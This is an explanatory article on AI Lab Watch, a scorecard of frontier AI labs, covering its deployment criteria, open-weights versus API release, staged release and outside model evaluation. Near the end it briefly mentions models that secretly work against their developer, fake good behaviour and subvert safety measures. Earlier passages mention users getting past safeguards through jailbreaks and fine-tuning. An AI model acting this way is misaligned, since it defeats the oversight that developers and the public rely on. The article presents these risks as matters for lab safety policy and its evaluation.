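# AI Lab Watch's scoring of frontier labs' deployment and release decisions

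## AI Lab Watch and the ways a lab can release a model

AI Lab Watch was a public website that graded leading artificial intelligence companies on what they were doing to avert extreme risks from their own models. Zach Stein-Perlman, who had written about these companies' safety policies since 2023, launched it on 30 April 2024 and maintained it until September 2025. Its main feature was a scorecard of "labs", the usual term for companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. The scorecard covered practices such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and protecting them from theft.

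The first version of AI Lab Watch had a "deployment" category, which covered how a lab releases its models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and cut them off, but it permanently loses both abilities if it publishes the model for download. Stein-Perlman's 2025 rewrite dropped the deployment category and graded labs on preventing misuse instead.

### Origins and aims

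In October 2023, days before an international AI Safety Summit, the UK government published 42 recommended practices for frontier AI companies, and six companies released their own safety policies at its request. Stein-Perlman co-wrote a rapid review with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and six others that compared the companies with the government's list and found that they fell short. AI Lab Watch later took a similar approach, but Stein-Perlman wrote the list himself and intended to keep the results up to date.

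Stein-Perlman worked on AI Lab Watch alone, though he thanked Michael Keenan for most of the web development. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) described the project as unincorporated, unfunded and unaffiliated with any organisation or person. It presented the site as a collection of information on what labs should do and what they were doing. The site was still in beta, and Stein-Perlman asked readers for better criteria, missing sources and help finding the project an institutional home. Ben West commented on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, that people had talked about such a site for some time but nobody had been willing to go through the pain of making it.

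The site's purpose was less settled. One reader assumed it was meant to pressure the labs, which would take a fair amount of public attention, and asked whether that was right. Stein-Perlman answered on 2 May 2024 that the original goal had involved getting attention, but that he had realised weeks earlier he was not on track to get it. He said he had launched the site largely to collect feedback on whether to continue and with what goals. He thought the site would still have little attention even if it got a thousand times more. In his view, a scorecard for the public would need a credible organisation behind it, recognised experts to do the scoring, and criteria that more people could agree with and that focused less on existential risk. He expected somebody else to produce one soon.

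The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, first issued a report card on AI companies in December 2024. The second edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), had six outside experts give seven companies letter grades in six domains, on evidence that included everyday concerns such as user privacy and the watermarking of AI output. The institute listed AI Lab Watch among the efforts that inspired the index, and took over its tracker of the labs' published safety research as evidence. The index has also drawn press coverage, which AI Lab Watch did not. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered a later edition, in which no company did better than a C+. AI Lab Watch was more useful to people who already followed the labs closely and wanted the details in one place.

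### How the scorecard worked

The basic unit was the criterion, a single action or policy for which a lab could earn points. One criterion, for example, asked whether a lab gave outside parties access to its models so that they could test for dangerous capabilities. Stein-Perlman looked for public information on each point, awarded credit, and grouped related criteria into categories, so that every lab had a percentage score in every category. He then gave each category a share of the total, the category weight, and combined the results:

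overall score = sum over all categories of (category weight × the lab's score in that category)

A lab with 40% in a category whose category weight is 10% thus gains four points out of a possible hundred.

According to the home page of AI Lab Watch (2025), as it stood on 13 July 2025, Stein-Perlman chose the proportions based on how important a matter currently was for safety and how much signal the criteria could capture about it. A vital practice could therefore count for little if outsiders had no good way to observe it.

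Security was hard to score. Dan H, a commenter on the launch post, objected that Google protected its assets better than OpenAI or Anthropic because it had far more practice, and mentioned that Google relied on physical security keys, which other companies did not use consistently. Stein-Perlman shared the impression but replied that he could not find objective criteria, based on public information, that would capture it, and asked for suggestions. He therefore published security scores that he suspected of missing a real difference between companies. Another commenter, Linch, questioned whether a list of actions was the right basis for judging labs. Linch argued that a lab inside a large technology company has other sources of revenue, so its incentives may differ from those of a firm that depends entirely on AI, whatever safety measures each has adopted.

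Stein-Perlman wrote on the home page, "I endorse the words more than the numbers," and called the scores on particular criteria largely judgment calls. Announcing the rewritten scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) repeated that he did not feel great about the numbers and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds asked why, in that case, the page had so many of them. Stein-Perlman answered that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute. One of the site's designers added that the table helped readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose.

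Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant. It is the weighted share of the available points that a lab earned, not the probability that the lab will avoid a catastrophe. A commenter on the 2024 launch had already pointed out that the scorecard compared labs with one another without certifying any of them, so a lab could come first and still pose a risk that reasonable people would find unacceptable. On this reading, the race to build more powerful systems was a given, and the scores showed only which labs were pursuing it more responsibly. The lab in first place in July 2025 had an overall score of 27%.

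### What a lab can still do after release

The main question in a release decision is who will hold the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes six levels of openness, from fully closed to fully open. Four options matter for AI Lab Watch: internal use, release through an API, release of the weights, and staged release, which can apply to an API release or a weights release.

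**Internal use.** A lab can keep a model to itself and use it, for instance, to write code or speed up work on the next model. In his post *Staged release*, dated ten days before AI Lab Watch launched, Stein-Perlman noted that "deployment" includes use inside the lab, while "release" requires outside users. The lab keeps every form of control over an internal model, and outsiders may not know that the model exists.

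**API release.** An API (application programming interface) lets customers send inputs to a model and receive its outputs while the weights stay on servers that the lab or a partner controls. Researchers call this kind of controlled interface "structured access". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists its benefits to the developer, which can enforce its rules on use, monitor what users do and revoke their access. The developer can refuse a single request, ban a customer or withdraw the model. It can also establish who a user is before granting some kinds of access, a check known by the banking term "know your customer" (KYC).

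Users can get around these safeguards. They find "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, and some have removed safeguards by fine-tuning a model (training it further on new examples) through the API itself. But the lab has a chance to notice and respond. In his August 2025 post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all now said their strongest models might help extremists create biological weapons. A lab with such a model has to stop extremists from misusing it through the API, and for this the companies relied on classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous outputs. It also has to stop them from stealing the weights, since a thief can run the model without the classifiers.

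In an **open-weights release**, the lab publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) studied the practice under a 2023 executive order, and the *Background* chapter of its report describes three consequences. Anyone can customise the model at far lower cost than training a new one, for example to teach it a neglected language or to remove its safeguards. The developer can no longer see who is using the model or withdraw it. People can also run the model on their own machines, which suits a hospital or bank with confidential data but prevents the developer from monitoring its use.

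Deleting a model's files from a hosting site does not help much once people have copies. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point where anyone could stop the distribution. Licences can forbid harmful uses, though NTIA found them hard to enforce. Legal orders have more effect on the largest models, because people tend to run those in commercial data centres rather than on laptops. A developer can also give the weights only to vetted researchers.

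In a **staged release**, a lab first releases a model narrowly or in a weaker form, then finds and fixes problems before going further. Stein-Perlman explained in *Staged release* that for open weights, this means publishing a less powerful version first. He found no precise definition for models behind an API, but the lab might start with a weaker version or a small number of users, or switch off some functions, such as fine-tuning, for the first weeks.

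If trouble appears in the first stage of an API release, the lab can close access again, but after the first stage of an open-weights release, it can only hold back the versions it has not yet published, and only if it keeps them secure. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights afterward. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the weights leaked 12 days later.

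| Option | Monitor use | Refuse requests or ban users | Withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| API release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staged API release | Yes, with fewer users to watch at first | Yes | Yes, at any stage |
| Staged open-weights release | Not for published versions | Not for published versions | Only versions still unpublished |
| Open-weights release | No | No | No |

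### GPT-2, the original staged release

The term "staged release" entered general use with GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI built it in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. It published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, that month, followed by the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI delayed the larger models because it feared people would use them to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive social media posts.

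OpenAI did not have the schedule from the start. It first withheld the full model, then adopted the "staged release" label in May, according to MIT Technology Review. Some researchers thought the caution was sensible, and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

During the nine months, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and gave four research institutions access to the larger models. In August it said that it planned to publish the full model within a few months, but might reconsider based on partners' findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version. The partners' findings were mixed. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out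 of 10, against 6.72 for the version before it. OpenAI took the small gap as a reason to release the full model, and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI had no record of what people did with the weights they downloaded, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that states and other skilled groups were hard to observe. Holding back the full model also did not stop others from using the technique. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had published larger language models. OpenAI still completed its release schedule, partly to give later developers an example of a full staged release.

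### Timeline of the scorecard

- **30 April 2024:** Stein-Perlman launches AI Lab Watch, with a deployment category that grades how labs release their models.
- **26 May 2025:** Stein-Perlman announces a new scorecard, with the content redone from scratch and misuse prevention in place of deployment.
- **September 2025:** Stein-Perlman stops maintaining the site and leaves a notice that he may return to it or hand it to someone else.

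## The 2024 deployment category: what it asked and how labs scored

In the deployment category, Stein-Perlman graded what a lab did to keep outsiders from misusing its models, starting with whether outsiders could download them. The 2024 scorecard covered Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. It does not seem to have covered xAI, since the questions Stein-Perlman sent to labs that spring have no section for the company. At launch, he said he could add more labs but expected that better presentation was more important. By July 2025, AI Lab Watch had columns for xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

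*I made a new safety scorecard* announced a rewrite of AI Lab Watch in May 2025, and most of the 2024 numbers disappeared with it. The category weight, the points for each criterion and the labs' deployment percentages are missing both from the later site and from the discussion around the launch. The main criteria and many of the grounds for judging each lab survive, largely in posts that Stein-Perlman wrote in April and May 2024. The few remaining figures come from other parts of the scorecard. For example, one commenter was surprised to see Microsoft with 1% for risk assessment, and Anthropic's overall score started at 45%. The overall scores could be off by a point, since some were one point higher in a Google sheet that Stein-Perlman also posted, probably because the site rounded down.

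### What a lab had to do

A lab could meet the first criterion by keeping its most powerful models private or releasing them through an API or something similar. A lab that published weights could also meet it by naming a specific risk-assessment result that would make it stop, perhaps a test in which the model gave a novice real help with a biological weapon. A lab that has not decided in advance what would be too dangerous may find out only after the release, when it is too late. The second option also allowed a lab to publish weak models if it planned to hold back stronger ones. Elsewhere, however, the site stated that the criteria required keeping weights private. Stein-Perlman acknowledged the contradiction when readers objected to the category.

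Other criteria called for particular protections, such as enforcing the terms of service. Terms that forbid harmful uses do little unless the lab looks for violations and acts on them, for instance by closing accounts. Stein-Perlman quoted Google DeepMind's rules against extracting model weights, bypassing safety features and using its API to build competing models, and asked whether and how the company enforced each one. He asked the same about its list of prohibited uses.

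Know-your-customer (KYC) checks make it harder for someone to misuse a model anonymously or to return after a ban. If a new account requires only an email address, a person who loses one account can open another within minutes. Stein-Perlman asked whether labs required "nontrivial KYC for some types of model access", so a lab could have reserved the checks for riskier functions such as fine-tuning.

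Stein-Perlman also asked at least three labs about other practices, though it is unclear which of these earned points under deployment. He asked what the labs did to resist jailbreaks, both during training and while the model was in use, and whether they did anything to avoid helping others create powerful models. A rival can train a second model to imitate the first one's answers, or try to reconstruct the first from its outputs, and the original lab can't control the copy. Stein-Perlman was undecided about system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a user's input. He thought they might not prevent misuse at all, in which case he would leave them out.

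He gave staged release a lower priority than most of his other requests. In *Staged release*, he tentatively asked labs to launch frontier models without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). Alternatively, a lab could limit fuller access to trusted users, or to a group of other users small enough to monitor closely.

Stein-Perlman doubted that staged release achieved much in early 2024, because new releases rarely advanced the frontier far and no model had yet shown warning signs of dangerous capabilities. A lab that tested its models thoroughly before release and monitored them well afterward would hardly need stages. But it seemed to him that no lab did all of that very well, which strengthened the case for a cautious first release.

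Some labs were already limiting fine-tuning. According to a comment under Stein-Perlman's *Questions for labs* (2024), OpenAI had offered it for GPT-4 through an experimental access programme since at least November 2023, and Anthropic's API did not include it, though customers could ask for it. Users could apparently fine-tune Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. The limits at OpenAI and Anthropic may have had little to do with safety, since other commenters thought fine-tuning might be costly or awkward to set up for a new model.

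### The questions to labs and the replies

Stein-Perlman published *Questions for labs* on 1 May 2024, the day after the scorecard went live. He had sent the questions to the labs about a week earlier, except to Microsoft, which he could not reach. Many were requests for information about safety practices that he could not find described publicly, and others were complaints. He thought it "pretty uncool" for a lab to break a commitment or leave it ambiguous, or to take credit for a measure that outsiders could not assess.

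Stein-Perlman received one reply, from someone writing in a personal capacity who answered none of the questions. He said later that he had not expected answers and was not trying to shame anyone for not answering. One reader remarked that a company would need to consult its lawyers before answering some of the questions in writing, such as what Anthropic owed its investors.

The silence is therefore weak evidence of what the labs were doing. It could still affect their scores, because Stein-Perlman relied on public information. A lab that checked its customers' identities without telling anyone would look the same to him as a lab that did not check.

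### The grounds for each lab

Meta had the most trouble with the first criterion. The site stated that Meta released all its weights. One commenter disputed this because the company had held back many image and video models. Stein-Perlman asked whether any level of risk or capability would lead Meta to stop releasing weights. Meta could have met the criterion by answering clearly in public, without changing Llama, its family of open-weights language models. It did not publish a framework on the subject until 2025.

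He also asked whether Meta measured the risk of autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running without human help. Meta's approach to releases has since changed. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes a mix of open and proprietary releases over the previous year.

OpenAI, like Anthropic and Google DeepMind, kept the weights of its strongest models private, so the three differed little on the first criterion. Stein-Perlman mostly asked OpenAI about gaps in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models and restricting dangerous ones. The framework's deployment commitments seemed to cover only external release. He asked whether OpenAI would also commit to safeguards for models its own staff used, since Anthropic's policy counted internal use as deployment.

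Another possible gap was that the framework did not bind Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. Stein-Perlman's impression was that OpenAI had to share even dangerous models with Microsoft, which could then deploy them unsafely without OpenAI breaking its own rules. He also argued that the framework's "Critical" risk threshold was too high if a model just below it could already cause a global catastrophe.

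Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft said the two companies had defined capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's release. They had set up the process in 2021 and used it on several frontier models, including GPT-4. Stein-Perlman wanted to know what the thresholds were, how the companies measured capabilities and whether they could share the documents staff prepared for the board. Without those details, outsiders could not tell what result would stop a release.

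**Google DeepMind** had not yet made the kind of commitment he wanted when he sent the questions. He hoped it would promise to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set at least one risk threshold, and state how that threshold would affect deployment decisions. He also wanted a plan for arguing that a model with dangerous capabilities was safe. By 26 May the company had published a Frontier Safety Framework. DeepMind and Google had several councils and teams with safety duties, but he found it hard to tell from outside whether they made anything safer. His impression was that Google could overrule DeepMind whenever it wanted, and he asked to be corrected if he was wrong.

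After Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, people were confused about whether it had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Stein-Perlman asked whether Anthropic still considered itself bound by that or any other deployment commitment outside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the tests and safeguards it applies as models become more capable. He also asked why the company had not cleared up the confusion.

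Anthropic's policy mentioned tests only "during model training and fine-tuning". This worried him because people find better prompts and tools after a release, which can make an existing model more dangerous. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who worked at Anthropic, told him that the wording was a drafting error. He said Anthropic intended its three-monthly tests to continue during deployment and had acted accordingly all along. He added that a recently formalised policy on reporting non-compliance met the site's criteria for letting staff raise safety concerns.

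Stein-Perlman updated the site and raised Anthropic's overall score from 45 to 48. It is unknown how much of the increase, if any, came from the deployment category. He had not finished reviewing the feedback, most of his questions to Anthropic were still open, and no other lab had sent substantive corrections. The tests during deployment were not new, and only Stein-Perlman's knowledge of them had changed. Other labs might have gained points in the same way if someone there had written to him.

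### Whether outsiders tested models before release

A lab's decision to release a model depends partly on tests of what the model can do, and Stein-Perlman wanted independent experts to run some of them. In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (26 May 2024), he wrote that METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. He was correcting a common belief among people in AI safety that METR routinely saw models before release. The only recent pre-release sharing he knew of was Google DeepMind's with the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body.

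Labs more often used external red-teaming. As he described it, a lab typically gives several experts in a field such as bioengineering about 10 hours each to try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. Model evaluation requires specialists in drawing out a model's abilities, who run standard tests they may have spent 10,000 hours developing. He did not accept red-teaming as a substitute for model evaluation.

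| Lab | Outside evaluation for dangerous capabilities before release | External red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 1.5 Pro, with limited access | Yes, for Gemini |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, by METR in 2023; none known for Claude 3 | Yes, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
| OpenAI | GPT-4, by METR in 2023; none known since | Yes, for GPT-4 |
| Meta | None known | Yes, on the same risks as Anthropic, plus explosives |
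| Microsoft | None known | Still building the capacity |

Stein-Perlman argued that evaluators should get deeper access than customers will have. If evaluators fail to find a dangerous capability in a version without filters or safety training, customers are less likely to find it in the protected version. Evaluators should get the deepest access to open-weight models, since anyone who downloads the weights has full access too.

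By this standard, Google DeepMind's tests fell short. When a reader suggested on 1 May that the company deserved credit for working with the UK institute, Stein-Perlman replied that the access had been very limited. He later corrected his account because he had overlooked the outside testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Those testers had access for several weeks and could turn the safety filters down or off, according to a comment on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. However, the model had been through safety training, and they could not fine-tune it. DeepMind's record was therefore better than he first thought, and its recent record was better than those of the other four labs.

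The labs had some reasons for their reluctance to give outside evaluators early access. It increases the risk of leaks about products and capabilities, and Anthropic reported that working with METR had taken significant scientific and engineering support. One commenter with first-hand knowledge of that project blamed temporary problems, saying that Anthropic was rebuilding its deployment systems while METR needed a reliable connection, and that both organisations kept changing their contact people. Stein-Perlman could see why deep access might be hard to provide, but not why a lab could not share ordinary API access early. Another commenter had heard from someone at one of the labs that outside evaluators were very slow and that the lab's own staff were far better at drawing out a model's capabilities.

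It was also unclear what the labs had promised. Politico and the UK government reported that companies had committed to give the UK institute access before deployment. Stein-Perlman suspected that this was a misreading of a session at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, which had produced no specific commitments, and did not understand why the labs had not clarified this.

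## The dispute over open weights and staged access

### Objections at the launch

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and criticised the security scores as "Dan H" under the launch post, thought the deployment category had a misleading name. To him, "deployment" suggested output filters that make a product more annoying to use, but the category seemed to penalise open-sourcing, the common but loose term for publishing a model's weights. He considered this odd because he thought open-sourcing was "not clearly bad right now". If the category was mainly meant to penalise it, he wanted the name to make that clear.

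Hendrycks also disputed the site's statement about Meta's weights. He said the company held back image and video models because of deepfakes, and quoted Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta would decide whether to open-source a model after seeing what problems it and others observed and what it could mitigate. Hendrycks took this as evidence that Meta weighed costs and benefits. He was right about the site's wording, but the correction does little to help Meta under the first criterion, because Zuckerberg named no test result that would stop a release, and deciding case by case leaves Meta free to publish any model.

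Hendrycks said he would not read the replies, so others continued the argument. A second commenter, who had earlier given Stein-Perlman feedback on the project, initially disagreed with Hendrycks but called the problem a bug after rereading the criteria. An open-weights lab could meet the first criterion by naming a result that would make it stop, but other criteria asked for specific countermeasures, such as know-your-customer (KYC) checks and enforcing the terms of service. A lab cannot consistently impose either on people who have downloaded the weights.

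The same commenter argued that these countermeasures were not worth their drawbacks for current models, because those models posed little risk. An identity check puts off some honest customers, and it has no benefit if the model cannot help anyone do serious harm. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the list of 42 recommended practices, also tied checks to risk, suggesting stricter ones, such as identity verification, for models with more dangerous capabilities or fewer safeguards, and for very heavy use. It advised companies to weigh any check against the loss of privacy and access.

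The commenter would have asked labs for a credible plan to introduce the countermeasures once models became powerful. On this view, Meta's release of Llama 3 70B, then its newest large model, was probably good, as long as it was part of a good overall policy, set no bad precedent and revealed no secrets about the model's design.

### Credit for a plan

Stein-Perlman agreed that the criteria were flawed, but he had not put much effort into clarifying them because he did not think it would change any lab's score. This seems right for Meta, the lab with the most to gain. In spring 2024 Meta had not published a threshold for withholding weights, so it could not have earned credit for a plan that depended on one. The wording could still affect what labs did next. An open-weights lab that set a good threshold would have earned the points for the first criterion but still been unable to earn those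 for KYC and enforcement.

He proposed that a lab could meet the KYC criterion either by already using KYC or by showing that it was prepared to and naming a capability or risk threshold at which it would start, provided the threshold was not too high. He thought other criteria could work the same way but saw problems. A lab might be able to introduce a measure but find it hard to show that it could. It might also reasonably have no plan yet, especially if its models were well behind the frontier, and he said the deployment criteria mostly did not work for such labs.

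He also wondered about a lab that published a risky model to inform or frighten people because it judged that the benefit outweighed the danger. He thought a perfectly responsible lab might conceivably do that and perhaps should get full points, but he noted that a scorecard that allowed for every such case would be harder to read.

The next commenter in the thread raised the opposite worry, that a lab could earn points "by just saying you'll do something", and firmly opposed this for security. The commenter thought a lab should have to show that it actually protected its weights, and that no demonstration that it *could* protect them would be fully convincing. Still, the commenter considered a server that withstood well-funded professional attackers to be reasonable evidence for part of that task.

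There is a good reason to treat security and KYC differently. A lab can add identity checks to an API when a new model needs them, and require existing customers to pass them. Security takes years to build, as Hendrycks pointed out, and a lab cannot recover weights stolen in the meantime.

Hendrycks had also complained in the same comment that the scorecard gave too many points for voluntary commitments, which companies can easily break. His two complaints are hard to satisfy together, because Stein-Perlman's remedy for the first would have given labs more ways to earn points for commitments.

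Later events made the worry about promises more serious. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that every company policy it studied in August 2024 used capability thresholds and committed the developer to safeguards as models approached those thresholds. By July 2026, according to Axios, outside reviewers were accusing companies of "moving the goalposts". Those reviewers assigned the grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which urged Google DeepMind to make its thresholds measurable and to reverse its backsliding on commitments to pause.

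A scorecard could limit the damage by crediting only precise promises. The UK government had recommended thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached them. A lab could still rewrite such a threshold, but a grader could more easily spot the change and take the points away.

### A hypothetical case

A hypothetical lab rates its models from 1 to 5 by how much they could help someone make a biological weapon. It publishes weights only at levels 1 and 2. It has publicly committed to offering models at level 3 or above only through an API, with identity checks and bans for misuse, and it has already built and tested the system. Its newest model is at level 1, outside testers agree with the rating, and the lab publishes the weights. The first two criteria in the table are Stein-Perlman's, in both versions. For enforcement,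 the last column assumes that he would have amended the wording as he did for KYC.

| Criterion | Original wording | Amended wording |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the most powerful models private or behind an API, or name a result that would stop weight releases | Met: a level 3 result stops them | Met, for the same reason |
| Use KYC | Not met: anyone can download the model anonymously | Met, if the grader finds the plan credible and level 3 low enough |
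| Enforce the terms of service | Not met: the lab cannot see what users do or cut them off | Met, on the same conditions |

If the three criteria were worth equal points, the lab would score 33% under the original wording and 100% under the amended one. (The real point values are lost.)

Under the original wording, the lab could try to earn the KYC points by also selling API access to the model and checking those customers' identities. But anyone it turned away could download the same model for free, so the lab would get credit for a check that didn't keep anyone from using the model.

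Now suppose the lab publishes weights up to level 4 but still promises identity checks from level 3. It has both thresholds that the amended wording requires, but people can avoid the checks at levels 3 and 4 by downloading those models anonymously. The checks only work if the lab stops publishing weights at or below the level where the checks begin. A grader therefore has to compare the two thresholds as well as confirm that both exist.

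The rating could also be wrong. If an API lab learns after release that its level 1 model is really at level 3, it can add identity checks that week, but the lab that published the weights can't. The UK government suggested setting thresholds low so that a company acts before a model reaches the most worrying level. An open-weights lab needs a wider safety margin than an API lab. The amended wording rightly gives the invented lab credit for good planning, but a score of 100% would hide that the lab cannot reverse a mistaken release.

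### Open weights in the UK and US reviews

Six months before AI Lab Watch launched, Stein-Perlman had worked on a scorecard with a similar problem. In a 2023 rapid review from Cambridge, he, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues gave each company 0, 1 or 2 points for each of the UK government's 42 practices, for a maximum of 84. Anthropic came first of six companies with 82%. Meta came last with 48%, an F on the review's scale, and lost most of its points on securing model weights and preventing misuse. The reviewers linked this to Meta's strong support for open-sourcing.

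They explained the preference for API release by quoting the government's document, which says that a company keeps control over a model behind an API. The same passage acknowledged that open access to low-risk models may improve safety because more people can examine and test them.

The government had also said that its section on misuse focused on models offered through an API. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues applied it to Meta anyway, so Meta lost points for missing safeguards that the government had listed with a different kind of release in mind. One could reply that losing those safeguards is the main drawback of publishing weights and that a score should reflect it. That argument is good for a model dangerous enough to need the safeguards, but much weaker for a low-risk model, where the government itself saw benefits in openness.

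In the *Recommendations* chapter of its 2024 report, the US agency NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on publishing weights were appropriate at the time or that they never would be. It looked at marginal risk, the danger that publishing weights adds beyond what people could already do without them. A ban would also have made it harder to gather the missing evidence.

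NTIA recommended that the government choose early warning signs for each risk, a threshold for each sign, and a set of possible responses, which could include limits on publishing weights. Officials would then collect evidence and act if a model crossed a threshold. This resembles the second commenter's position, except that the government would make the plan instead of the lab. Both accept publishing for now, provided someone has decided in advance what would change that. But NTIA acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively, so a strict grader would hesitate to call such a plan credible.

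Timing matters because a capability may be impossible to remove once an open model has it. NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between the leading closed models gaining a capability and open models matching it. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* put the gap at about six months and expected it to stay there. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal for releasing open-weight models responsibly, describes open models as rapidly catching up. Six months already gives a government little time to notice a new capability, assess the danger and pass a rule, which is a strong argument for setting thresholds early.

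NTIA also warned against thresholds based only on a model's size. The 2023 executive order had defined the models of concern partly as those with tens of billions of parameters. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 8 billion, was too small to qualify but beat the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. AI Lab Watch's first criterion avoided this problem by requiring a risk-assessment result.

A scorecard could also give open-weights labs points for protections that still work after a download. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, considers two techniques among the most important for open-weight models. One is choosing training data carefully, which lowers the risk of a release. The other is giving auditors full access to the model so they can measure the risk before the developer decides whether to publish. With criteria like these, Stein-Perlman could have given the invented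 lab credit for things it had already done and relied less on its promises.

### The case for releasing in stages

Stein-Perlman thought a lab with good testing and monitoring would have little need for staged release. *Staged release* added that the lab had to leave a safety margin in case its tests had missed a dangerous capability, make the model hard to jailbreak, and extend its monitoring to the data customers used for fine-tuning.

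He expected staged release to become more important once a fairly small advance in capabilities could enable catastrophic misuse. By that reasoning, the case for staged release was stronger by August 2025, when four labs were warning that their models might help extremists create biological weapons.

Stein-Perlman tentatively asked labs to hold back fine-tuning and powerful scaffolding at first when they release closed models that might be noticeably better at some harmful task than anything already released. He admitted that he had "just made this up" and asked for better ideas. He knew of only one analysis of the subject, a dissertation by Toby Shevlane, and did not recommend reading it.

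One reader pointed out that users normally build their own scaffolding, so a lab would find it hard to withhold. Another reply suggested that a lab might have better scaffolding, perhaps because it had trained the model to use it, and could keep it private for a while. Rate limits and monitoring could stop users from building some scaffolding themselves.

Another commenter on *Staged release* accepted that a lab did not need stages if its model did little more than earlier ones and had no weaknesses that broader testing would reveal. But the commenter thought the disagreement was also about the public release of weights, which the request did not cover. Staged release means not publishing weights immediately, and the commenter wanted to demand it for any model that its developer claimed matched or exceeded the frontier. The commenter criticised "companies like X", presumably meaning Elon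 Musk's xAI, for publishing weights without stages and for skipping testing and red-teaming.

The case for staged release is stronger for open weights than for an API. A lab that releases its model through an API can keep monitoring users after the full release, so a cautious first stage adds only some extra protection. For a lab that plans to publish weights, an initial period behind an API is its only chance to watch how outsiders use the model and still change its plans. The invented lab could offer its model through an API for three months, with identity checks and enforcement, and meet all three criteria as Stein-Perlman originally wrote them. It would stop meeting two of them once it published the weights, even if the trial had turned up no misuse.

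## The 2025 scorecard: misuse prevention replaces deployment

### Why the deployment category disappeared

When Stein-Perlman redid the scorecard from scratch in May 2025, he said the content was up to date and better, but he did not explain why deployment was no longer a category. His other writing suggests that he worried less about a lab's customers than about thieves and the models themselves.

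In October 2024 he had listed his priorities for labs in a blog post, *What AI companies should do*. The first was security, meaning that a lab should be able to protect its model weights at short notice, even from the best state-backed hackers. The second was control, which means preventing harm even if a lab's own model is secretly working against it, for instance by monitoring what the model does inside the company. Preventing misuse by outsiders came third, and he was unsure it belonged there. He thought almost everything on the list was worth its cost, except misuse prevention, because misuse "has positive second-order effects". He did not elaborate, but presumably he meant that a small incident could push companies and governments to act before a large one.

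The post still included advice on releases. Once a model might have dangerous capabilities, a lab should offer it through an API or something similar instead of publishing the weights, block suspicious requests, and identify suspicious users. If a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse remained, the lab should release the model more narrowly or cautiously. Meta could still have published a weak model under this advice, so it avoided much of the earlier dispute over open weights.

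By early 2025, Stein-Perlman was telling people that control and security mattered most for a relatively responsible company. In August, in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, he gave four reasons for ranking misuse through an API low. He considered it a fairly small risk compared with some others. A lab also only has to stop its model from adding to the help people can already get from open, stolen or poorly protected models, and the methods for doing so are largely known. Finally, he expected everyone to notice that misuse was serious before it became catastrophic, and companies could then stop offering their models widely.

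The last reason does not hold for open weights, because a lab cannot withdraw them. The second reason makes open weights more important, because each capable open model lowers the standard that every API lab has to meet. His argument supports giving API safeguards a small share of the score, but it is a poor reason to stop grading labs on publishing weights.

### Where the release questions went

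The new scorecard had seven categories. Under misuse prevention, labs were expected to "prepare to prevent catastrophic misuse for deployments via API" once their models could enable catastrophic harm. Internal use came under scheming risk prevention, which concerned models that fake good behaviour and subvert safety measures to gain power. Labs could earn credit in the category on boosting safety research by giving outside safety researchers deep access to their models. Another category covered preparations to protect weights and code from the most capable state hackers.

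None of the seven category descriptions on AI Lab Watch's home page mentions labs deliberately publishing model weights. The home page does not list individual criteria, so a criterion may still have covered this, but it was no longer the main subject of any category.

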